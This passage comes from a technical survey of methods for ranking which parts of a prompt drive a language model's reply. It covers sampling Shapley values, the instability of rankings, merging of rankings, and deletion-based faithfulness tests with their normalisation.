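Sampling is unnecessary here because eight measurements give the exact answer. With 20 sentences, however, 276 orders can take more than 5,000 runs, and even 276 is optimistic. When the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the estimated gap falls below two standard errors about half the time. The investigator needs nearly 560 orders for an 80% chance of passing that threshold.

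Choosing the orders well is more efficient than sampling more of them. If the investigator follows each order with its reverse, the average difference for a pair is 0.5, −1 or 2. The variance of these averages falls to 1.5, so 24 pairs, or 48 orders, make the gap equal two standard errors. This works for the same reason as pairing each subset with its complement.

A and B have equal Shapley values, so sampling more orders will not settle which comes first. In any single order their contributions differ by 6 or 9, so a random sample will usually put one of them ahead, and a repeat may put the other ahead. Here the instability reveals the tie.

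### Testing which ranks are settled

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, devised a test of how far down a ranking the order is reliable. It compares the top score with all the others. If the lead is large enough, the test verifies the first rank and compares the second score with those below it. It continues in this way until a comparison fails. When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the condition for verifying the top rank is

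(φ₁ − φ₂) / √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂) ≥ z,

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the two estimated scores, σ² is the variance of a unit's individual contributions, n is the number of contributions sampled for it, and z is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. The test allows for the fact that the investigator chose the top unit after seeing the scores, when a lucky estimate may have put it there. The error rate applies to the verified ranks together: the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%.

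The formula adds the two variances, which is correct when each unit has a separate sample. If every unit's contributions come from the same random orders, the sum should be replaced by the variance of the differences between the two units' contributions in each order. For A and C, the sum is 15.25 and the variance of the differences is 17.25, because C adds least in the order where A adds most.

A related test checks whether the top K units are the right set, whatever their order. The investigator fixes K in advance, and each of the K units must score clearly higher than every unit outside the set. For the budget notes, the test of order should verify nothing, because A and B tie for first place. With enough samples, the test of sets can still confirm that A and B are the top two. The test of sets is therefore the better choice for an investigator who only wants a shortlist.

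Goldwasser and Hooker tried the tests on neural networks that classify tabular data, not text. For each of five datasets, they explained each of 30 inputs 50 times with each of two Shapley estimators. The share of runs with a wrongly verified rank or set never exceeded the chosen error rate. For more than a quarter of the inputs from the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 records and 20 features, the test at the 5% level could not verify even the top feature. The median number of verified ranks on this dataset was one.

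A rank can be correct but unverified if the two features are nearly tied or the sample is too small. The proportion for prompts could be higher or lower, depending on how far apart the scores are and how many runs the investigator can do.

An investigator who keeps adding runs and retesting until a test succeeds will exceed the 5% error rate, because each new test is another chance for a false success. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. One is a stricter test that remains valid however often the investigator repeats it. The other, StableSHAP, discards the samples for the two units it failed to separate and draws new ones, using the formula above to estimate how many it needs. This puts most of the runs where the order is in doubt. In one example from census data, the top-ranked feature needed only its initial 100 samples.

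### When the model writes a new reply each time

Repeating a measurement gives almost the same value if that value is the log-probability of the original reply. If the investigator can see only text, the value can vary between runs because it depends on which reply the model happens to write.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined how randomness in a model's replies affects whether the Shapley axioms hold. In their experiment, GPT-4.1 mini (2025) named the most likely disease from a list of symptoms. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to 0.2. Each symptom was a unit, and the value was the embedding similarity between the new reply and the reply to the full list.

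Efficiency fails if the program generates a new reply each time the Shapley formula needs a subset's value. The formula adds that value when a unit has just joined the subset and subtracts it when another unit is about to join. The two terms cancel only if the value is the same both times. Suppose the program adds the budget notes in the order A, B, C. It measures A alone as 6 when A joins, but a new reply gives 5 when B is about to join. A then gets 6, B gets 1 and C gets 4, for a total of 11 instead of 10.

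Symmetry and dummy still hold, but only conditionally. Naudot and colleagues state that the dummy axiom applies only if the measurements show no change, and they do not claim that this is likely. With random replies, a symptom that the model does not use will seldom meet that condition, so it will usually get a small positive or negative score.

Caching restores all three axioms. The program stores one reply for each subset and reuses it, so each subset has a single value and the terms cancel again. For ten symptoms, this also reduces the number of calls from 10,240 to 1,024. But each stored value contains the random error of one reply, so clearing the cache and starting again may produce a different ranking, even though both satisfy the axioms exactly. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model seem less random than it is in use.

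Averaging several replies reduces the noise but does not restore efficiency if the program draws a new batch each time it uses a subset. If the program instead stores each subset's average and reuses it, efficiency holds for the stored averages, which have less random error than single replies.

For long prompts, the investigator also has to choose between more perturbations and more replies to each one. Suppose the program averages m randomly sampled contributions and measures each r times. The variance of the resulting score is

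σₚ² / m + σ_g² / (m × r),

where σₚ² is the variance between contributions and σ_g² is the variance from random replies. If the total m × r is fixed, the variance is smallest at r = 1. A new perturbation is therefore usually more useful than another reply to an old one, although the investigator needs some repeats to estimate σ_g².

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) measured both kinds of randomness together by analyzing the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" ten times, with 64 perturbations each time. The standard deviation of the token scores was only 0.0046 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023). The scores for Claude 2.1 (2023) and Llama 3.1 70B (2024) varied more. One prompt is not enough to compare models, and a small standard deviation does not guarantee a stable ranking, because tokens with nearly equal scores can still swap places.

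Setting the temperature to zero may not remove the randomness. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) measured how much language models' results on reasoning tasks vary between runs and found that they still varied at temperature zero. An investigator should therefore send the same perturbed prompt several times and measure the variation.

The model may also change between analyses, for example when its owner updates it. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a preliminary test on ten variants of a model, made by adding small random numbers to its parameters. The average correlation between their token rankings was 0.637, where 1 means the same order. These rankings came from attention weights, so the result only suggests what might happen to perturbation scores.

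### Disagreement between methods

In one recent test, different methods shared fewer than half of their top-ranked tokens on average. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, applied five methods to DeBERTa-v3 (2021), a language model they used to classify medical abstracts. They compared each method's top 20 tokens using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. Two lists of 20 that share ten tokens score 0.33.

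The agreement index averaged 0.31 for SHAP and LIME and 0.27 across all pairs of methods. Random lists from a text with 100 distinct tokens would score about 0.11, so the methods agreed more than they would by chance. But the test used only five abstracts, and the index for SHAP and LIME ranged from 0.14 to 0.53. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that methods agree more in categories where the model is more accurate, but one abstract per category is too few to establish this.

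Two methods can also agree on which units matter but disagree on their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of tabular credit data, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. The rank correlation among those eight was 0.43, which was not statistically significant, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

Methods sometimes agree. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports moderate to strong agreement between SHAP and two methods based on gradients, the slopes of the model's output. But the study ranked 116 features inside a language model rather than parts of a prompt.

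Methods that differ in only one choice can still produce different rankings. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues changed only the scalarizer, the average rank correlation between the rankings from BERTScore and those from one alternative was 0.75 for one model-task pair and 0.83 for another.

Sarpong and Commey argue that each method has its own definition of importance, so when two methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which one is correct. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value rank the budget notes differently because they define importance differently. Disagreement is better evidence of error when both methods estimate the same quantity. If KernelSHAP and an average over random orders give clearly different Shapley values for the same value function, at least one estimate is wrong.

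### Merging several rankings

When results disagree, some researchers merge them. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, look for the result closest to all the originals, which depends on how they measure distance. The mean minimises the sum of squared differences from the original scores, and the median minimises the sum of absolute differences. The Kemeny–Young rule uses only the order of the units and chooses the ranking that reverses the fewest pairs across all the original rankings. The Borda count, also from voting theory, adds up each unit's ranks and puts the unit with the lowest total first.

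Applied to three rankings of the budget notes, these rules do not all agree:

| | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 4 | C |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | A and B |
| Banzhaf value | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.25 | A and B |
| *Mean of the scores* | 2.42 | 2.42 | 3.42 | C |
| *Median of the scores* | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 | A and B |
| *Borda count (sum of ranks)* | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 | A and B |

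The Kemeny–Young rule also puts A and B first. That order reverses two pairs, both in the leave-one-out ranking, while putting C first would reverse four. The mean puts C first because leave-one-out separates C from the others by 4 points, while the other two methods separate them by only 0.5. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues raise the same objection to averaging language systems' scores across benchmarks in *What are the best systems?* (2022), because the benchmark with the largest scale can determine the result.

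The Borda count and the Kemeny–Young rule can disagree too. Suppose four sentences are ranked W, X, Y, Z in two runs and X, Y, Z, W in a third. The Borda count puts X first because its ranks have the lowest sum, 5, compared with 6 for W. The Kemeny–Young rule puts W first because two of the three rankings place it above every other sentence. Finding the Kemeny–Young ranking can take too much computation when there are many units, so Colombo and colleagues use the Borda count as an approximation.

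A weighted average gives some methods more influence than others. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) weights each method by its results on tests of faithfulness, stability and simplicity. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) calculates, for each prediction, the weights that perform best on a chosen test. On image models, its weights optimised for faithfulness gave lower infidelity than a simple average or any single method.

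The consensus ranking then depends heavily on the choice of test. If the infidelity test uses single deletions, the best weights for the scores in the table are 1 for leave-one-out and 0 for the other two, so the "consensus" is just the leave-one-out ranking.

### Why a consensus can still be wrong

Merging works well against random noise. Suppose each of m analyses gives a unit its correct score plus independent noise with variance σ² and an error b that is the same in all of them. The expected squared error of the mean is

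b² + σ² / m.

More analyses shrink σ²/m but do not change b². For example, if every method deletes text, b might come from how the model responds to the broken sentences that remain.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that the mean of several explanations is at least as close to the correct explanation as those explanations are on average. They conclude that merging is better than using one method alone, but the proof doesn't establish this, because the best single explanation may be closer than the mean. Decker and colleagues show that the gain from merging depends on how much the explanations differ, so merging identical rankings brings no gain. They also acknowledge that a weakness common to all the methods may carry over to the merged result.

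When the averaged scores come from different methods, there may be no single correct explanation for their mean to approach. For example, C's mean score of 3.42 is neither the effect of deleting C nor its average contribution over all orders. Averaging repeated runs of one method is therefore easier to justify than averaging leave-one-out and Shapley scores, which are more informative side by side.

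A stable ranking can be unfaithful. If the reply is fixed and the computation has no randomness, leave-one-out produces the same ranking on every run and misses the reply's dependence on the day each time. A program that ranked sentences by their position in the prompt would be equally stable without running the model.

Editing the input can also change the ranking. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added typos, deleted or shuffled words, and rephrased texts, then checked whether the top word under leave-one-out changed. It changed in about 47% of cases for BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), but in 8.3% for Llama 3.1 70B (2024). The rates were similar among cases where the model's prediction stayed the same.

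A low rate could mean only that the model is very confident. If deleting any one word leaves the recorded probability unchanged, all the words tie at zero. Zhang and colleagues break ties by choosing the leftmost word, so that word would stay on top through most edits even though the scores contain no information about what the model used. A change in the ranking can also be correct. If the edit deletes the word the model relied on most, a faithful ranking has to put another word first.

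## Deletion and retention tests

A ranking that is the same on every run can still be wrong about the model, so researchers also check rankings against the model's behaviour. The most common check removes the top-ranked units from the prompt and measures how much the output changes. Another check keeps those units and removes everything else.

### The measures

Let N be the full set of n units and Tₖ the k units at the top of the ranking. Then

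comprehensiveness(k) = v(N) − v(N without Tₖ)

sufficiency(k) = v(N) − v(Tₖ).

As before, higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency count as more faithful. When v is the log-probability of the original reply, comprehensiveness is the same as the top-k log-probability drop, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues use to test ContextCite:

log p(R | N, Q) − log p(R | N without Tₖ, Q).

Each k gives a separate test, and different values of k can favour different rankings. Many studies therefore average over k. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, define the area over the perturbation curve as

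AOPC = (1/n) × Σ [v(N) − v(N without the first k units)], summed over k from 1 to n.

The curve plots the model's output against the number of units removed, and the AOPC is the average gap between the curve and the original output. The AOPC is an average comprehensiveness if the investigator removes units from the top of the ranking down. Working from the bottom up gives an average sufficiency, because removing the n − k lowest units leaves the top k.

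The linear datamodeling score (LDS) gives the top units no special role. The investigator draws m random ablation vectors, runs the model on each, and predicts each result by adding up the attribution scores of the units that remain. Then

LDS = ρ(actual probabilities, predicted sums),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 if the predictions put the m prompts in exactly the right order, and it is near 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the results.

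The budget notes show how much the choice of test matters. Leave-one-out ranks the hour first (C, A, B), and the Shapley value ranks the two copies of the day first (A, B, C). A and B tie in both rankings and are listed alphabetically.

| Test | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall when the top one is removed | 4 | 0 | Leave-one-out |
| Fall when the top two are removed | 4 | 9 | Shapley |
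| Fall when only the top one is kept | 9 | 4 | Shapley |
| Fall when only the top two are kept | 0 | 4 | Leave-one-out |
| Average comprehensiveness (AOPC) | 6 | 6.33 | Shapley |
| Average sufficiency (AOPC) | 6.33 | 6 | Shapley |
| LDS over all eight subsets | 0.57 | 0.81 | Shapley |

Leave-one-out does better when the test removes one sentence, and the Shapley value does better when it removes two. Both results reverse when the test keeps sentences instead of removing them. The averages are close, partly because the last step removes all three notes and lowers the score by 10 under any ranking.

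The LDS separates the two methods more clearly. Leave-one-out's scores of 0, 0 and 4 predict that a prompt with only sentence A has the same value as an empty one, although A adds 6. The error in the Shapley values is smaller. They predict a higher value for A and B together (7) than for A and C together (6.5), but the true values are 6 and 10.

### Results for ContextCite and MExGen

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini (both 2024). They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about whole Wikipedia articles (TyDi QA), the multi-article questions of HotpotQA, and news articles to summarise (CNN/DailyMail). They attributed each sentence of a reply separately and removed the top one, three and five source sentences. They compared ContextCite with four other methods:

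- leave-one-out;
- attention, which adds up the model's average attention weights on each source sentence;
- gradients, which measure how steeply the reply's log-probability responds to small changes in a sentence's word vectors;
- similarity in meaning between the source sentence and the reply.

With 32 ablations per reply, ContextCite matched or beat all four baselines on both the top-k drop and the LDS. Leave-one-out averages 166 runs on TyDi QA, so ContextCite did at least as well there with about a fifth of the runs. On the news articles, which average 32 sentences, the two methods need about the same number of runs. Any advantage ContextCite has there must come from removing many sentences at once, which can reveal effects that single deletions miss.

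Attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini, so a method that works on one model may need to be tested again on another. In a smaller experiment with Llama-3-70B (2024), ContextCite again performed best.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also scored single words instead of sentences, using Llama-3-8B on the DROP reading test. ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but its LDS was lower than for sentences. They suggest two reasons. A statement may depend on many words, whereas ContextCite assumes that few units matter, and words depend on each other more than sentences do, which makes a sum of separate scores less accurate.

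They also replaced ContextCite's equal weights with the KernelSHAP weights and kept the rest of the procedure. The method found sentences whose removal caused larger drops when it used equal weights. The gap was widest with the fewest ablations, so sampling error probably explains much of it, and the result is weak evidence about whether exact Shapley values would do worse.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the methods in MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software library. PartitionSHAP groups tokens into clusters and gives every token in a cluster the same score. They removed the top-ranked text a little at a time, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting fall, so a larger area is better:

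| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBART (2020) | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 (2023) | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large (2022) | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

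The areas are comparable only within a row, because the models and output measures differ between rows. L-SHAP tied with C-LIME in the first row and beat it in the third, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that C-LIME consistently did best.

The DistilBART rows also suggest that the scoring rule is not the main reason for the lead over PartitionSHAP. Leave-one-out, which has the simplest rule, beat PartitionSHAP by 3.4 and 3.5 points. Like C-LIME and L-SHAP, it uses MExGen's way of dividing the text into sentences and phrases. With Flan-UL2, a much larger model, leave-one-out fell behind PartitionSHAP, and the lead of C-LIME and L-SHAP shrank to about a point or less.

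One comparison does divide the text the same way for both methods. Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave MExGen's units to a version of LIME from another software library, Captum, and allowed it at least as many runs as MExGen. On XSUM with DistilBART, removing the text that MExGen ranked highest still had a larger effect than removing the text that LIME ranked highest.

C-LIME's curve stayed above PartitionSHAP's up to at least the top 10% of tokens, but the curves crossed further along. A study that removed half the text instead of stopping at 20% could have reached a different conclusion, just as removing two of the budget notes reverses the result of removing one.

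The choice of output measure, or scalarizer, also affects the results. In two of three tests on XSUM, C-LIME generally did best when the test used the same scalarizer as the ranking. Rankings based on log-probability did well in all three tests, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability when it is available.

### Comparing scores across models

All these results compare rankings of the same model's inputs, but some researchers also use deletion tests to compare models, for example to find out whether a change makes a model harder to explain. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) did this for pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it needs less computation. They removed up to 16 attention layers, the parts that let each token draw on earlier ones, from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They then ranked tokens with LIME and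 KernelSHAP and averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. Both scores measured changes in the model's confidence in its predicted answer.

Under both methods, the top-ranked tokens generally overlapped less with those of the original model as more layers were removed. Pruning also tended to lower the comprehensiveness of LIME's rankings. Removing 16 layers from Qwen3 8B (2025) lowered comprehensiveness on the BoolQ questions from 0.603 to 0.396 and accuracy from 87% to 73%.

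But faithfulness scores and accuracy often moved separately. The clearest case is Llama 3 8B (2024) on BoolQ:

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (LIME) | Sufficiency (LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

Taken literally, the results mean that LIME's explanations became much less faithful when the model lost one layer and recovered when it lost three more. Three other datasets show a smaller dip and recovery, so an unlucky sample of questions is unlikely to be the cause. Tropeano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to how pruning affects explanations.

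These scores may also reflect changes in the model that are unrelated to the quality of the explanations. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls, so it cannot exceed the model's initial confidence. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that pruning tends to make models less confident, and that this alone can lower both measures.

Edin and colleagues show that the problem goes beyond confidence. For example, two models might each add up fixed weights for four words and output 1 when all the words are present. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Each weight is its word's exact contribution, so ranking the words by weight is the most accurate explanation possible. As the words are removed in that order, the first model's output falls by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls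 by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. The second explanation looks more faithful only because its model relies on fewer words.

Redundancy has an even larger effect. Suppose one model outputs 0.7 if *either* of two words is present, plus 0.3 if either of two others is. A second model has the same weights but requires *both* words of each pair. Edin and colleagues tried every ranking of the four words and found that average comprehensiveness ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for the "either" model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the "both" model. The worst ranking for the "both" model therefore scores higher than the best ranking for the "either" model.

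Their remedy is to rescale each score between the limits for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC).

For the budget notes, the limits are 4.67 and 6.33. On average comprehensiveness, the Shapley ranking scores 1, the best possible, and leave-one-out scores 0.8. On average sufficiency, where 0 is best, the Shapley ranking scores 0.8 and leave-one-out scores 1, the worst possible. How poor both rankings were on sufficiency was not apparent from the raw scores of 6 and 6.33. The best order for sufficiency is one copy of the day, then the hour, then the second copy. This order has the lowest possible comprehensiveness, which is a small instance of the conflict between criteria that Shanklin and colleagues proved.

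An older form of normalisation divides by the fall caused by removing the whole input. It would not help with the "either" and "both" models, because that fall is 1 for each of them.

Edin and colleagues measured the limits for versions of BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) trained on different datasets. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. They then compared the orders given by raw and normalised scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. On longer Yelp reviews, the correlation for average sufficiency was 0.47 for the order of models and 0.97 for the order of explanation methods. On news articles, the correlations for average comprehensiveness were 0.25 and 0.90.

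Normalisation often changes which model looks easiest to explain, but seldom changes which method looks best for a given model. For one model and one input, the limits in the formula are constants, so rescaling cannot change the order of the methods. It can change the order only when scores are averaged over many inputs, because it changes how much each input counts.

The criticism therefore mostly doesn't apply to the comparisons within ContextCite's and MExGen's tests. It applies more to the comparison of pruned models, because each pruned version is a different model with its own score limits, and Tropeano and colleagues compared raw scores. A fall in comprehensiveness might mean that LIME explained the pruned model less well, or that the highest possible score for that model was lower. Edin and colleagues found eleven earlier studies that had compared raw scores across models.

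Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. An exact search tries all n! orders of the n units, so Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds orders one unit at a time and keeps only the best B at each step. It needs about B × n² runs of the model. With B = 5, a prompt of 100 units needs about 50,000 runs, which took around a minute with BERT but would take much more computation with a current language model. The models trained on news articles needed B = 1,000 for stable results. Edin and colleagues suspect that a large B is needed when several words must all be removed before the output changes, because a search with a small B discards the first steps of such a combination.

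### Removing words in part

Deletion tests use only the order of the units and, for a given k, treat the top k alike. If two methods rank the same two words highest, they get the same result when those two are deleted, even if one method scores the words equally and the other gives nearly all the credit to one of them. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed a softer test that uses the scores themselves. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. To test retention, they keep each number with a probability equal to the token's attribution score and set it to zero otherwise. To test removal, they keep each number with a probability of one minus the score. A token with a score of 0.9 therefore keeps about 90% of its numbers in the retention test and about 10% in the removal test.

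If D is the fall in the probability of the original prediction, and D₀ is the fall when the whole input is zero, the measures are

soft sufficiency = 1 − D(retention) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D(removal) / D₀.

Higher scores are better on both measures. Zhao and Aletras hoped that partial removal would also keep the input closer to what the model saw in training. On four classification tasks, real attributions scored better than random ones in 53% of comparisons with soft comprehensiveness, against 39% with the ordinary version.

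Zhao and Shan adapted the measures to models that generate text when they tested ReAGent. In their version, D is the Hellinger distance between the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the disturbance:

D = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√p(w) − √p′(w))² ), summed over every token w in the vocabulary.

This counts any change in the probabilities, including changes that leave the original token's probability the same.

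Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this approach. Because the scores double as probabilities of staying in, a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text. The expected number of words kept is simply the sum of the scores. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B (2024), the results were:

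| Source of the scores | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. DeepLIFT also works backwards through the model. Value Zeroing is a perturbation method that sets a token's internal representation to zero. Random numbers came second on soft sufficiency, evidently because they left so much of the review in place.

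Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen for each method and input so that the average score equals a fixed target π. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the words. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

Suppose two methods rank three words in the same order, but the first gives scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the second gives half of each. The original test keeps 1.5 words on average for the first method and 0.75 for the second. With π = 0.5, the first method's scores stay the same, and a power of 0.447 turns the second method's scores into 0.70, 0.54 and 0.26. Both methods now keep 1.5 words on average, but the test can still give them different results because the second set of scores is more even. The corrected measures therefore depend on the relative sizes of the scores as well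 as their order, and the sizes may not matter to an investigator who needs only a ranking.

After the correction, no method was clearly best on soft sufficiency across Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B (2024). Grad-ELLM had the highest average soft comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them that lead comes from one dataset, BoolQ, where it scored 2.40. Soft comprehensiveness can exceed 1 because a partly erased prompt may change the model's output more than an empty one does. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 on that model, behind attention and Value Zeroing, which both average 0.57.

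ReAGent was the only method in the comparison that replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. It averaged 0.761 and 0.502 on soft comprehensiveness for the two models, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. Huang and Chan limited it to 32 steps to save computation, so a longer run might do better.

The amount of text kept can distort tests with whole sentences too. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces ESCI, a method for models that return only text. ESCI trains a small network to assign each prompt-reply pair an energy, a number that is low when the two fit together. A second network learns to select the prompt sentences behind a given sentence of the reply. Once trained, this second network needs no further runs of the language model.

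Their test has the language model write a new reply from the selected sentences alone, and another from the remaining sentences. It then measures how well each new reply preserves the target sentence, for example by whether the reply entails it:

faithfulness gap = preservation with the selected sentences − preservation with the remaining sentences.

A method could score well on this test by selecting the entire prompt, since the model would still reproduce the target from the selected text and couldn't do so once that text was deleted. ESCI's training penalizes selecting too much. When Rezaee and colleagues test other methods against ESCI, they keep every sentence with a positive score, and the number of sentences kept can differ widely between methods. A fairer comparison would fix the number of sentences, as Huang and Chan do for words.

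### Judging deletion by deletion

As Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge, no method can beat leave-one-out on a test that removes one unit, because leave-one-out scores each unit by the same drop in value that the test measures. ContextCite could at best tie with it at k = 1, so its wins over leave-one-out on the top-k drop must have come from removing three or five sentences.

The same trick works for the averaged tests. The beam search that Edin and colleagues use to find the highest possible AOPC also produces the order that achieves it. Anyone could present that order as an explanation and get perfect or near-perfect normalised comprehensiveness without any further evidence about the model. Edin and colleagues cite earlier researchers who objected on these grounds that a deletion test is itself a way of assigning importance, so a good result may show only that the ranking method resembles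 the test.

Some of the evidence fits that objection. Rezaee and colleagues compared methods on biographies that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from lists of facts. LIME and leave-one-out both delete sentences, and LIME's top sentence was among leave-one-out's highest-scoring sentences in 76% of cases. The figure for attention was 43%. A test that also deletes sentences therefore gives LIME a built-in advantage over attention.

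ESCI is a partial case. Its second network learns to give the selected sentences low energy and the remaining sentences high energy. This objective is the faithfulness gap, with energy in place of the language model's replies. Rezaee and colleagues then measure the gap using the language model's actual replies, so a good result would show that the energy network had learned something true about the model it imitates.

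The same reasoning can be used to defend ContextCite. Each of its scores estimates how much removing a sentence lowers the log-odds of the reply, so further ablations are the natural way to test it. The test is circular only if it reuses the measurements that produced the scores, as the one-unit test does for leave-one-out. In the Antarctica example, ContextCite used 32 of about 3 × 10²⁹ possible ablations, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that its scores will predict the results of the rest.

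The prediction can also fail, as the lower scores for single words show. It fails for the budget notes too, because no set of three scores can predict all eight values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few ablations for each prompt, computing the LDS on them, and using the result to decide whether to trust the scores.

This defence is sound, but more limited than a high LDS might suggest. In the Antarctica example, the predictions fall into four clusters, according to whether each of two important sentences is present. A formula with only those two sentences would put most random prompts in roughly the right order, so a high LDS would give almost no information about how well the other 96 sentences are ranked.

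Random ablations can also miss a model's dependence on a fact that the context repeats many times. If ten sentences state the same fact, uniform ablation removes all ten in one prompt out of 1,024 on average. With 32 ablations to fit the scores and 32 more to test them, there is a 94% chance that every prompt contains at least one copy. The scores would then show no dependence on the fact, and the held-out test would not reveal the error. Detecting the dependence requires deliberately removing all ten sentences together.

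Other errors affect the fit and the test equally. Suppose a context gives a man's year of birth as 1990, and the model's reply states that year and then his age. When ContextCite explains the statement about his age, it holds the earlier part of the reply fixed, so the model can work out the age from the year already stated there. Deleting the source sentence therefore has little effect, and the sentence gets a score near zero. The held-out ablations hold the same words fixed, so their results agree with that score even though the age ultimately came from the source sentence.

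Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. If the model then changes its answer about who visits San Francisco, the sentence about Charlie gets credit for an effect that the edit created. Every held-out ablation that drops the sentence creates the same effect, so the effect is predicted correctly and the error goes undetected. To expose it, an investigator would have to change the sentence differently, for instance by replacing Charlie's city but keeping his name.

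## Changing the perturbation method or retraining the model

One way to expose errors caused by deletion is to change the perturbation method. Another is to train the model on enough text with gaps that such inputs are no longer unusual, and then check whether the ranking still does well.

### How damaged text lowers a score

Language models learn mostly from complete sentences, so a prompt with half its words missing is an out-of-distribution input. The original reply may become less probable because the missing words contained evidence, or because the remaining text is garbled. The measured drop in probability does not separate these two causes.

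Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect of garbling can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, a network's classification accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%. They then trained the same type of network from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way, and it reached 64%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed, so most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on such pictures.

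Damage of this kind does not always change a ranking. Suppose the value of the budget notes fell by an extra 2 for every missing sentence, only because gaps make the text odd. The leave-one-out scores would rise from 0, 0 and 4 to 2, 2 and 6, and the Shapley values from 3.5, 3.5 and 3 to 5.5, 5.5 and 5. Neither ranking would change. Comprehensiveness for the top two sentences would rise by 4 under any ranking, including a random one.

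Unequal damage is more serious. Suppose the notes began with the heading "Notes from the planning call", and deleting it made the layout so unusual that the value fell by 5. Leave-one-out would then rank the heading above sentence C, although the heading gives neither the day nor the hour.

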